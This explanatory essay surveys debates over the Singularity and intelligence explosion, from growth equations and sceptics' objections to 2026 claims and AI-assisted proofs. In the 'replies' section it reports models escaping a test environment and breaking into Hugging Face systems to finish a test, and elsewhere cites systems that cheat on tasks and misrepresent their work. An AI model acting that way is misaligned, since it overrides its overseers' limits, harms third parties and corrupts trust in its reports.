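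Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink without limit. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but improving only that part soon stops yielding gains, and other parts of the loop take months or decades. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) makes a related point about how long physical experiments take. Ord finds it plausible that growth will accelerate while AI takes over the research, then settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off.

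Whether that path counts as an intelligence explosion depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, which a fixed delay rules out. Chan and colleagues use it to mean years of progress within months or less, which a delay of a few weeks would hardly affect. The second definition is closer to Good's and matters more in practice. Ord notes that AI that made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, would bring a decade of progress every year.

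People living through rapid AI progress would find it hard to tell whether it was heading for a singularity. Ord shows that monthly growth can rise from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent, and keep rising in that pattern, without ever reaching one. Li and colleagues imagine an ideal observer who sees every idea arrive and tries to tell whether progress is accelerating or merely exponential. If each idea doubles the software's quality, the observer needs to see nine ideas to judge with 95 per cent reliability. By then about 17 months have passed and, on average, fewer than two months remain before the singularity.

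### Thorstad's critique

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that supporters of an intelligence explosion have not justified their central assumption that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate, and keep doing so until it is far beyond ours. He considers this an unusually strong claim that needs unusually strong evidence. Two of his objections directly concern the growth equation.

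He first argues that good ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and fellow economists calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. AI researchers would presumably also make the easy improvements first and leave harder ones to their successors.

The reply is that the equation already includes this effect, as β. The outcome depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and the chip industry is an awkward example for Thorstad. Over some forty years, chip density doubled about twenty times while research effort doubled about four times, which puts r at roughly 5, far above the threshold. Bloom and his colleagues measured effort by spending, so the figure for labour alone would be lower, but probably not five times lower. Progress in chips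 stayed steady because denser chips did not add to the supply of chip designers, and the industry had to recruit people instead. Full automation would remove that limit. Ideas do get harder to find, but that doesn't show that progress from a loop of AI researchers would die out.

Thorstad's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that more resources don't bring proportional gains in intelligence. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear improvements in performance. If research ability behaves the same way, each doubling of software quality adds about the same amount to it, and that amount matters less and less. The workforce would fall behind the growing difficulty of the problems, and there would be no runaway progress.

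Ord responds to the chess example by pointing out that chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. Neither ratings nor odds measure how much research a system can do. This weakens Thorstad's evidence and Chalmers's talk of proportionate gains in intelligence equally.

Another reply does not depend on AI becoming more intelligent. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. The workforce then grows in proportion to efficiency, even if Thorstad is right about intelligence. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and says that economists still have to model an actual *intelligence* explosion. He treats the labour version as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent. But Chan and colleagues concede that a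 huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might get much better at the measurable parts of AI research without improving much at anything else. Thorstad could accept the labour explosion and still doubt that it would produce anything like AI++.

His demand for strong evidence is somewhat less compelling when the target is more modest, such as making progress ten times as fast. In the worked example, that requires software to improve by a factor of about 360. Algorithms improved by more than that between 2019 and 2026, by the measure that Cunningham and colleagues use. Nobody knows whether another improvement of that size is possible, but it would be consistent with recent experience. An AI as far above us as we are above mice might require much more improvement.

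Most of the dispute is therefore about Chalmers's assumption of proportionality, which reappears in the growth equation as E = kA. Both sides accept that machines could do research and that ideas get harder to find, but they disagree about how much more research a given improvement in software provides.

The effective research workforce need not grow in strict proportion to A for progress to accelerate. If it grows as A^s, progress accelerates when λs is greater than β, which with the central estimates means any s above 0.72. A 10 per cent improvement in software would then have to increase the effective workforce by about 7 per cent. If the increase were only 5 per cent, progress would slow down.

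An AI company could estimate this number by giving successive models the same research problems and chips and comparing their results. Cunningham and colleagues have roughly estimated a similar figure from public data, for today's mix of human and AI researchers. They calculate that each additional point on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent for progress to keep accelerating by itself, and they estimate that the actual gain is about 9 per cent and rising.

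## Why do some scientists and economists expect it to be slow, or never to happen?

Thorstad's objections concern one loop, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI software. Other sceptics doubt that engineers can build such systems, or that the systems would change much outside a computer. Fisher and Severini describe the sceptics as an eclectic group, united only by the belief that AI will not live up to the highest expectations. Some deny that a Singularity can happen, some think it is possible but distant, and others expect a burst of fast progress that soon reaches a limit.

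People who say the Singularity will never happen often rely on a claim about the brain. Mind Matters News' *The Singularity — When We Merge With AI — Won't Happen* (2024) presents the view of computer scientist Erik Larson that such forecasts wrongly assume the brain is like a machine. IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum* is also sceptical of treating the brain as a computer with a messy wiring diagram. If they are right, copying a mind into a computer could be impossible. But Good and Vinge's forecasts require only a machine that can out-think people, and such a machine need not work the way a brain does.

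### The complexity brake

Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a more careful case in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 essay for MIT Technology Review. Their main idea, quoted in the online collection *Existential risk from AI*, is the "complexity brake": the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theories they need. Kurzweil's forecast depended on brain science speeding up, but Allen and Greaves expected it to slow down. They granted that a Singularity might happen one day, but thought it would be "a very long time coming".

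AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes an essay in which Allen and Greaves argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. They saw three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three unlikely by 2045. Duplicating a brain, for example, requires knowing how its parts behave as well as having a good scan. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports their point that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight.

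In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that they had cited only his 2001 essay and appeared not to have read his book. He also disputed their claim, which the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, that evolution had precisely shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job. If every structure were unique, Kurzweil argued, the brain's design would fill trillions of bytes, yet it has to fit in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each, or some 750 million bytes. He estimated that removing repetition would compress this to about 50 million bytes, of which perhaps half concern the brain. A design that short must build the brain by repeating a modest number of patterns many times.

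The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that the brain is easy to understand. PZ Myers had already objected that a genome is not a blueprint, since building a brain also depends heavily on cells, chemistry and experience. Short instructions can also produce very complicated results. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet people have studied the game for centuries. AI Impacts thought the essay alone could not settle the dispute either, because it doesn't measure how fast brain science and AI were progressing or how far they had to go.

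Engineers have since made a lot of progress by the third route, creating something from scratch. Chan and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that in 2023 the best systems could only complete AI research tasks that take a person seconds, and that the best systems now can complete some that take experts hours or days. Engineers built these systems without a deep theory of human cognition, which is strong evidence against Allen and Greaves's claim that such a theory must come first. However, today's systems are not yet the software Allen and Greaves had in mind. The brake could also still slow brain implants and brain copying, where researchers can't avoid the biology.

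### Can a mind design a better mind?

The psychologist Steven Pinker told IEEE Spectrum in 2008 that there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". He said people had also imagined domed cities and jet-pack commuting, neither of which had arrived, and that sheer processing power is not "a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". The failure of those earlier visions is a reason for caution, but it doesn't address Good's argument. The pixie dust remark looks weaker now, given how much neural networks owe to cheaper computing. Pinker argued more convincingly in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that people gain knowledge by testing explanations against reality, and that a faster algorithm doesn't speed up those tests.

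François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, published a more systematic denial, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, in 2017. He argued that intelligence is always fitted to a body and an environment, so a human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive long. In his view, most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books and tools. No individual has ever designed anything smarter than a human, and a whole civilisation needed thousands of years to produce computers. He saw no reason why a single superhuman machine should do better.

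Yudkowsky replied the same year that human brains outperform chimpanzee brains in almost every environment, so some minds are more general than others. A mind only has to be good at the problems this universe contains, not at every conceivable one. Chollet's point about civilisation is harder to dismiss, but it applies best to a lone machine. Chan and colleagues estimate that an AI company could run the equivalent of millions of researchers. All of them would start with humanity's books and tools.

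The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, accepts that human-level AI is possible but thinks a hard takeoff unlikely. He thinks the difficulty of creating a mind probably rises faster than the mind's intelligence. If it rises with the square of intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could manage a design twice as difficult, which means a mind with √2, or about 1.4, times the team's intelligence. That mind would be only 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI that designed it. This assumes that the AI gets no more time than its makers had and can't build on their design. With either advantage, it might still improve on itself, though perhaps slowly.

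Naam also wrote that very little work on human-like AI was under way, because nobody had much incentive to do it. That is no longer true. Chan and colleagues write that leading AI companies now deploy more capital, relative to US national income, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

In 2019 Chollet published ARC, a set of puzzles designed to test for what he thought machines lacked. Each puzzle uses small grids of coloured squares and has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples, so memorised knowledge is little help. Language models did badly until December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 per cent using a very large amount of computing power. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to unfamiliar tasks in a way earlier models could not. He said it was not AGI, because people could still easily invent tasks that were simple for them and hard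 for o3. In 2025 he co-founded a company to build AGI, and said that his estimate of the time needed had fallen from about ten years to about five. This shorter estimate doesn't commit him to expecting an intelligence explosion, the subject of his 2017 essay.

### Is there a ceiling on language models?

LeCun has two main reasons for thinking language models are the wrong route. One is that their mistakes should accumulate as an answer gets longer. A model produces an answer one token at a time, and if each token has an independent chance e of sending the answer off course, the chance that n tokens stay on course is (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1 per cent, a thousand-token answer stays on course 37 per cent of the time, and a ten-thousand-token answer about once in 22,000 tries.

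Some research runs of half a million tokens succeed, although by that reasoning almost none should. The formula is wrong because it treats every error as permanent. Systems can recover from many of their mistakes when they can run their own code, read the error message and try again.

LeCun's other reason is that children take in far more data than language models do. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in some 20 million bytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10¹⁵ bytes in total. A large language model trains on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, about a fiftieth as much. He concludes that text can't teach a machine how the physical world works. Critics answer that most of what reaches the eyes is repetition, and that children born blind grow up just as intelligent.

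LeCun claims that human-level AI needs a learned model of the physical world. In 2022 he said that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023, ordinary chatbots were answering such questions correctly. But answering questions about a table is much easier than clearing one, and newer systems have not refuted his broader claim. He left Meta in late 2025 to build systems that learn such a model.

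The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. If he meant that progress was about to stall, he was wrong. On the index of AI capabilities that Cunningham and colleagues use, Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. For scale, one point separates Opus 4.8 from its immediate predecessor.

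Marcus's complaint about reliability has lasted better. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, say that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Marcus also listed five things in 2022 that he thought AI would still be unable to do in 2029:

- follow a film and say what is going on;
- read a novel and answer questions about it;
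- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description;
- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into symbolic form.

The last of these looks closest to being achieved, and the kitchen task looks furthest from it. The next section covers his reaction to the 2026 announcements.

Both men can fairly say that today's systems are no longer plain language models. Companies have added search, code execution and training by trial and error, and Marcus counts the use of code as a step towards the hybrid systems he had recommended. But if every successful addition confirms the objection, it is no longer a reason to expect slow progress, because companies can keep adding things.

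### More researchers, the same chips

Even an AI that could do all of a researcher's thinking would have to test its ideas by training trial models, which takes chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well extra thinking can make up for missing chips, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If the supply of chips is fixed, adding researchers keeps helping when σ is above 1, but there is a limit to how much it can help when σ is below 1.

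The table shows how much total research effort grows when a company adds researchers but no chips. For simplicity, it gives the two inputs equal weight.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the effort | 330 times | None |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | None |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |

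With σ above 1, runaway progress requires λ to be greater than β, as in the growth equation above. With σ below 1, it requires β to be negative, which means that each discovery makes the next one easier. Human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As wages rose relative to the price of computing, the companies used more research computing per employee, and the size of that response implies a σ of 2.58, well above 1. A second version, in which research depends on the number of experiments close in size to a company's largest models, gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing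 without extra experiments.

The two versions give different results because, relative to wages, computing became much cheaper while a full-size experiment became more expensive. As the price of computing fell, the companies bought far more of it per employee, as they would if it could replace staff. Experiments became more expensive because the companies' largest models grew even faster than computing got cheaper. The companies kept paying for experiments instead of replacing them with people. They would do this if experiments and people were each useless without the other.

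Neither estimate is very reliable. The study has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and no direct data on research computing. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research computing was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of full-size experiments never changed, so the second estimate depends on changes in headcount. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for the same company and year, with 90 per cent of research and development computing going to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not bias the estimates if the true ratio was constant, but outsiders don't know whether it was.

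The dispute is about whether experiments must keep growing along with the models. According to Chan and colleagues, small experiments may be a poor guide to what works in the largest models, though researchers can sometimes already extrapolate from very small experiments. If AI kept getting better at such extrapolation, it would need fewer chips for each discovery. A company could test this by giving its teams random amounts of staff and computing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

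Even with enough chips, progress might come in short spurts. Suppose that training involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing to zero, training would still need half as much computing as before, and the savings would stop there. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) studies a related limit, the tasks that only people can do. In its model these tasks hold back everything else, so the outcome depends partly on how quickly better AI shrinks their share. The model leaves out shortages of chips for training and experiments, so it doesn't show whether those shortages would stop an explosion first.

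### Laboratories, power and money

Some steps take a long time however clever the researcher is. Training a leading model, for instance, can take three months or more.

Physical science has much longer waits, and Luuk, who works in pharmaceutical research at Pfizer, has simulated their effect. His simulated researcher picks hypotheses from a pool and tests them one at a time. A cleverer researcher picks the best available hypothesis more often and a random one less often, but each test takes just as long. Suppose one hypothesis in ten is good. A researcher who picks the best one 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise guesses, will pick a good one 91 per cent of the time. One who picks the best only 10 per cent of the time will pick a good one 19 per cent of the time, so making the best choice nine times as often makes research less than five times as fast.

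When Luuk made each test take 100 times as long, to represent laboratory work rather than computer code, even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4. Real scientists might shorten the delays considerably by running many tests at once, inventing a quicker test or replacing some tests with calculations, which the simulated scientist could not do. These methods would help less with clinical trials of a brain implant, where doctors have to wait several years to see whether it does harm.

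Progress in software also depends on industries that grow more slowly than software. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, and continuing at that rate will take factories, electricity and a great deal of money. They also report that local opposition led American developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) treats chip factories, deliverable power and finance as separate limits on growth. It proves that if lenders cap borrowing and always charge interest, the capital behind AI can grow no faster than exponentially, which rules out infinite growth through investment but still allows very fast growth.

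### Tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a coming Singularity in economic statistics. His *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, considers how well machines can replace workers across the whole economy. If they can do so well enough, people can invest income in more machines, whose output pays for still more machines. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) explains that in Nordhaus's version, machines also become exponentially more productive for reasons outside the model, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. The 2026 paper's own model instead has the economy generate the data that improve its machines, and output can still become infinite.

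*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) argues that if production requires both machines and workers, growth stalls unless workers also keep becoming more productive.

Nordhaus reasoned that if a Singularity were approaching, economic statistics should show signs of it, such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of national income going to the owners of capital, approaching 100 per cent. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) reports that his tests mostly showed no Singularity nearby. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), he put growth of 20 per cent a year at least a century away. At that rate an economy doubles in less than four years, compared with about 23 years at 3 per cent.

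His data all predate ChatGPT, so the tests could not have detected anything that began with recent AI. They might also detect a change late, because an AI that was improving mainly at AI research would at first have little effect on national income.

Robert Gordon, another economist, expects slow growth because he thinks the best inventions are behind us. In his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, he argues that electricity, running water and the car transformed daily life in a way that can happen only once. US output per hour grew by about 2.8 per cent a year between 1920 and 1970 but only 1.6 per cent between 1970 and 2014, and computers revived growth only briefly, around the turn of the century. He projected 1.2 per cent a year up to 2040. US productivity grew faster than that in 2024, but one year is weak evidence against a long-term forecast. Gordon bases his forecast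 on inventions that could not themselves invent, so it is reasonable if AI remains a tool, but much less so if AI can take over research.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that even very capable AI would change society over decades. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes inventing a method from building useful products with it, and both from people adopting those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took around forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, since owners first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even more caution where mistakes can kill people, as in medicine. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so they don't use "normal" to mean unimportant.

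Company surveys so far support the sceptics. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by a total of 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

AI companies are the main exception to slow adoption, because they can use a new model for their own research as soon as it works. Slow adoption elsewhere would still reduce the revenue that pays for their chips, though for now investors cover much of the cost. Late in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with several of the people behind *AI 2027*, agreeing that a sufficiently strong AGI would not be a normal technology if a company built and deployed it soon. They still disagree about whether anyone will build one soon.

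### Denial, delay and limits

The same objection can rule out one kind of Singularity but only delay another. For example, if extra researchers can't make up for a lack of chips, software alone can't set off Good's intelligence explosion, but Kurzweil's merger might only be delayed until hardware gets cheaper. The table shows what each objection would imply if correct, and what evidence would count against it.

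| Objection | If correct | Evidence against it would be |
|---|---|---|
| The brain is not a machine (Larson) | Denies brain copying, but not superhuman AI | A working copy of an animal's brain |
| A mind can't design a better one (Chollet in 2017) | Denies an intelligence explosion | AI that builds more capable successors without human help |
| Brain science slows as it deepens (Allen and Greaves) | Delays the merger | Brain models that improve at a steady or rising rate |
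| Language models lack a model of the world (LeCun) | Delays AGI until someone finds another method | A language model that runs a robot in an unfamiliar home |
| Experiments need chips (Whitfill and Wu's second estimate) | Caps progress from software alone | Faster progress at a company whose computing stays flat |
| Tests take time (Luuk) | Caps the pace of physical science | Simulations that regulators accept in place of trials |
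| Organisations adapt slowly (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Delays the effects on society | A sharp rise in productivity across many industries |

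## Has the Singularity already begun?

In 2026 several heads of AI companies went from predicting the Singularity to saying it had begun. By the older definitions they were premature, because people still direct AI research and nobody has merged with a machine. The most modest version of the claim, that AI has begun to speed up science, is the best supported, and the evidence for it in mathematics is now very good.

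### What the company heads said

Elon Musk has made the claim most often. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, mentions a remark from January 2026 and similar ones from 2025 and as far back as 2017. On 22 July Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on X. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, places the post among similar remarks by Musk's rivals. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March that AGI effectively existed already, which is a different claim. On 20 May Demis Hassabis said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity" and described current AI agents as a dress rehearsal. He repeated the phrase in writing in July and, Business Standard reports, estimated that AI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. Marcus, who rejects the other declarations, calls "foothills" the safer word.

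Sam Altman's remark got the most attention. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said on a podcast released on 25 July. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) takes him to mean that AI can now improve itself, but he doesn't say that in the words it quotes. Altman had been more careful in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", where he wrote of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and added that this was not the same as an AI system updating its own code with complete autonomy. Marcus complains that the essay never defines the Singularity.

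The claims grew bolder in November, after an Anthropic mathematician used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity," Musk wrote on 22 November, as quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he neither named the system he meant nor offered evidence. On the same day Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made a short-term forecast in an essay warning that superintelligence "is arriving". According to Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, Wang thinks models are already intelligent enough to surpass people in every field and lack only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

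### Clark's lecture

On 17 October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the fullest case that the Singularity has begun, in a lecture to economists and officials at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. The text appears in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He defines the Singularity as a time when AI speeds up science and technology so drastically that people find it hard to keep up, and he says that 2026 has brought convincing evidence that it has begun.

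Like Thorstad, Clark accepts that new ideas are getting harder to find, but he thinks AI can reverse the trend by doing part of the work itself. This began with software, where Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. He expects science and robotics to follow. His early examples include solutions to old mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed from scratch with AI, largely AI-designed drugs in trials, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely. He says most of these uses rely on the same underlying model, so one better model could help many fields at once.

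Clark also stresses copying. He told his audience he was one human being who had needed almost 40 years to gain the experience for the speech. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) reports that he then asked what it would mean to run hundreds or thousands of copies of himself. Better AI would help researchers make discoveries that improve technology and infrastructure, and the better infrastructure would support more capable AI.

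Anthropic's economists modelled an extreme version, in which the US economy grows from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That is 43 per cent in four years, or about 9 per cent a year. No rich country grows that fast today, but this rate is less than half the 20 per cent a year that Nordhaus considered when he looked for an economic Singularity.

Clark's examples are weaker than his conclusion. He describes "first signs" in 2026 that AI systems "may be capable" of science at the frontier, which falls well short of showing that science as a whole has sped up. He also dates recursive self-improvement later than the Singularity. When pressed at a public conversation in June, he named 2028, according to Wisdom of Crowds. The two dates are consistent only because his October definition of the Singularity doesn't require AI to design its successors.

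### The replies

Business Insider asked several researchers about Altman's July remark, and most disagreed with him, Shivam reports. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that Altman believed it, because a month earlier Altman had given March 2028 as the date by which AI might do a "significant fraction" of the company's research. Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Nick Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, since current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training.

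James Barrat, who has long written about the dangers of AI, was the only one to agree with Altman. He argued that AI had already "slipped from our control". He cited an incident OpenAI had disclosed days earlier, in which its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for material that would help them complete the test. Marcus replied that a person at OpenAI had started the test with the usual safeguards off, and that a physical firewall would have prevented the break-in. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, noted that the models never departed from the goal of a high score. The incident is good evidence that companies can lose control of a system for days, but it provides little evidence about whether AI is improving itself. Barrat uses "Singularity" to mean something closer to an accident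 than to the intelligence explosion Good described.

Musk's November claim is about superintelligence. LeCun answered that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Driving is a poor test of whether AI meets Good's definition, which covers only intellectual activities. A better test is the set of ten tasks from Marcus's bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. An AI as good as the best humans should be able to do all ten, but by Marcus's count in the summer, existing systems could do no more than two. The autumn's mathematics might raise that number, but one theorem, however deep, doesn't show that AI is superior in nearly every field.

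### Has science sped up?

Mathematics is the best place to look for Clark's kind of Singularity, because computers can check the answers. The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, says where a certain function equals zero, and so describes how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge released his proof on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

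Alpöge's employer had an obvious interest in the result, but outsiders checked it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof one day later. A proof checker can't determine whether a formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by it, so the communities used the expert-vetted statement in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of MIT also verified it on his own computer. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, while Alpöge also claims a more general version.

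The proof is almost certainly correct, though hardly anyone can explain it. In IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Fields Medalist James Maynard says that no human yet fully understands it, and that he is "super excited" but slightly dissatisfied that it came from AI. At the start of December, no journal had published a complete account that people can read, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to pay its $1 million prize for a solution. People also did some of the work. Alpöge says he pointed Claude towards an approach that looked promising, and Claude then took it into mathematics that he had not fully mastered.

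The other large claim of the autumn concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September OpenAI reported a proof that a smooth flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on it. Li and colleagues note that the Clay institute called the problem apparently settled, and that the result doesn't resolve the corresponding question without an outside force. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says OpenAI used the same approach that he and Alpöge had been pursuing with AI tools. Others accuse OpenAI of using unpublished research, which it denies. If mathematicians were already close to a solution, OpenAI's 10,000 agents saved less time than the age of the problem suggests.

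Claims of AI progress have arrived faster than anyone can check them. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) and Bauschard's *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (2026) list many of these claims and identify those that still lack outside confirmation.

| AI-assisted result | Date in 2026 | Checking by about the end of November | Reported by |
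|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | July | Checked | Shivam |
| Breakdown of a fluid flow under an outside force | September | Written in Lean; formal evaluation continues | Li and colleagues |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | October | Lean versions of many; three withdrawn after a sign error | Li and colleagues |
| A faster method of matrix multiplication, in theory | October | Independent mathematicians wrote up and extended the argument | Bauschard |
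| A step towards defining the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid | November | Partly in Lean; "an answer in principle", according to the physicist involved | VentureBeat |
| Riemann hypothesis | November | Lean community certified it; no journal account | IBTimes Australia |
| Two proofs that the complexity classes VP and VNP differ | November | Both pass Lean; only AI readers judged whether Anthropic's formal statements match the claim | VentureBeat |
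| A quantum theory of gravity without matter | November | Unverified and contested | VentureBeat |
| Six papers by Google's AI agents | Autumn | No outside expert had checked any | Bauschard |

The half-year is remarkable even without the doubtful rows. The Clay institute announced its seven prize problems in 2000, and mathematicians had officially solved only one of them before 2026. Two strong claims then came within about three months, which is hard to explain unless AI has sped up work on some very difficult problems.

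The physics results are less secure, and physics is more like the rest of science than mathematics is. Mathematicians need no laboratory and can use a computer to check within a day whether a proof is valid. A new drug still has to go through years of trials, whoever designed it. Parts of mathematics therefore meet Clark's definition, but nobody has shown that the pace of science as a whole has changed much.

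### Does AI now build AI?

Bauschard thinks the Singularity has begun because AI is producing new knowledge, some of which people use to build better AI. One of his examples is matrix multiplication, the basic operation of neural networks. The number of steps needed to multiply two square tables of numbers with n rows grows roughly as n raised to some power. Before October the best proven power was about 2.37, and OpenAI's proof lowered it to 2.25. For tables with 10,000 rows, that would cut the work about threefold if nothing else changed. But the power leaves out constant factors, which can be so large that a method saves no time at any size people use, and so the theorem by itself doesn't make AI cheaper to train.

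More direct measurements come mostly from the companies' own records, which outsiders can't easily check.

| Measurement | Measured by | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adopts | Anthropic | Who decides what to build |
| Claude Mythos Preview made training code about 52 times faster; a skilled human managed about 4 times | Anthropic | Whether one internal test represents research in general |
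| Claude agents closed 97 per cent of the performance gap on a safety problem; two researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week | Anthropic | People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules |
| OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday by mid-August | OpenAI | How much of the running time was useful |
| The software tasks that Anthropic's models complete half the time grew from about 4 minutes to 12 hours of human work between March 2024 and early 2026 | METR, an independent tester | How the models do on work that is harder to score |

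The first four rows come from Shivam and from Li and colleagues, who add that OpenAI warns in its own report of two complications: extra computing power and the continued need for people to steer. The figure in METR's row rose about 180-fold, doubling every three months. That is very fast, but exponential growth alone is not a sign of a runaway. Anthropic's gaps between major models also shrank from 444 days to about 60, according to Shivam, though companies choose version numbers partly for marketing.

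The most important measure is how much AI speeds up AI research, and none of these figures provides it. METR's study of Anthropic, described earlier, comes closest. It implies a speed-up of about 1.7 times, with a wide margin of error. Independent researchers made the estimate, but from the company's internal data. Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures suggest that the loop can't yet sustain its own acceleration.

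On this evidence, AI is helping people build AI, probably a good deal, but it isn't building AI on its own. Anthropic agrees. In the account that reported the 97 per cent result, the company said that its models still have large gaps in judgement when they choose their own goals, and that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

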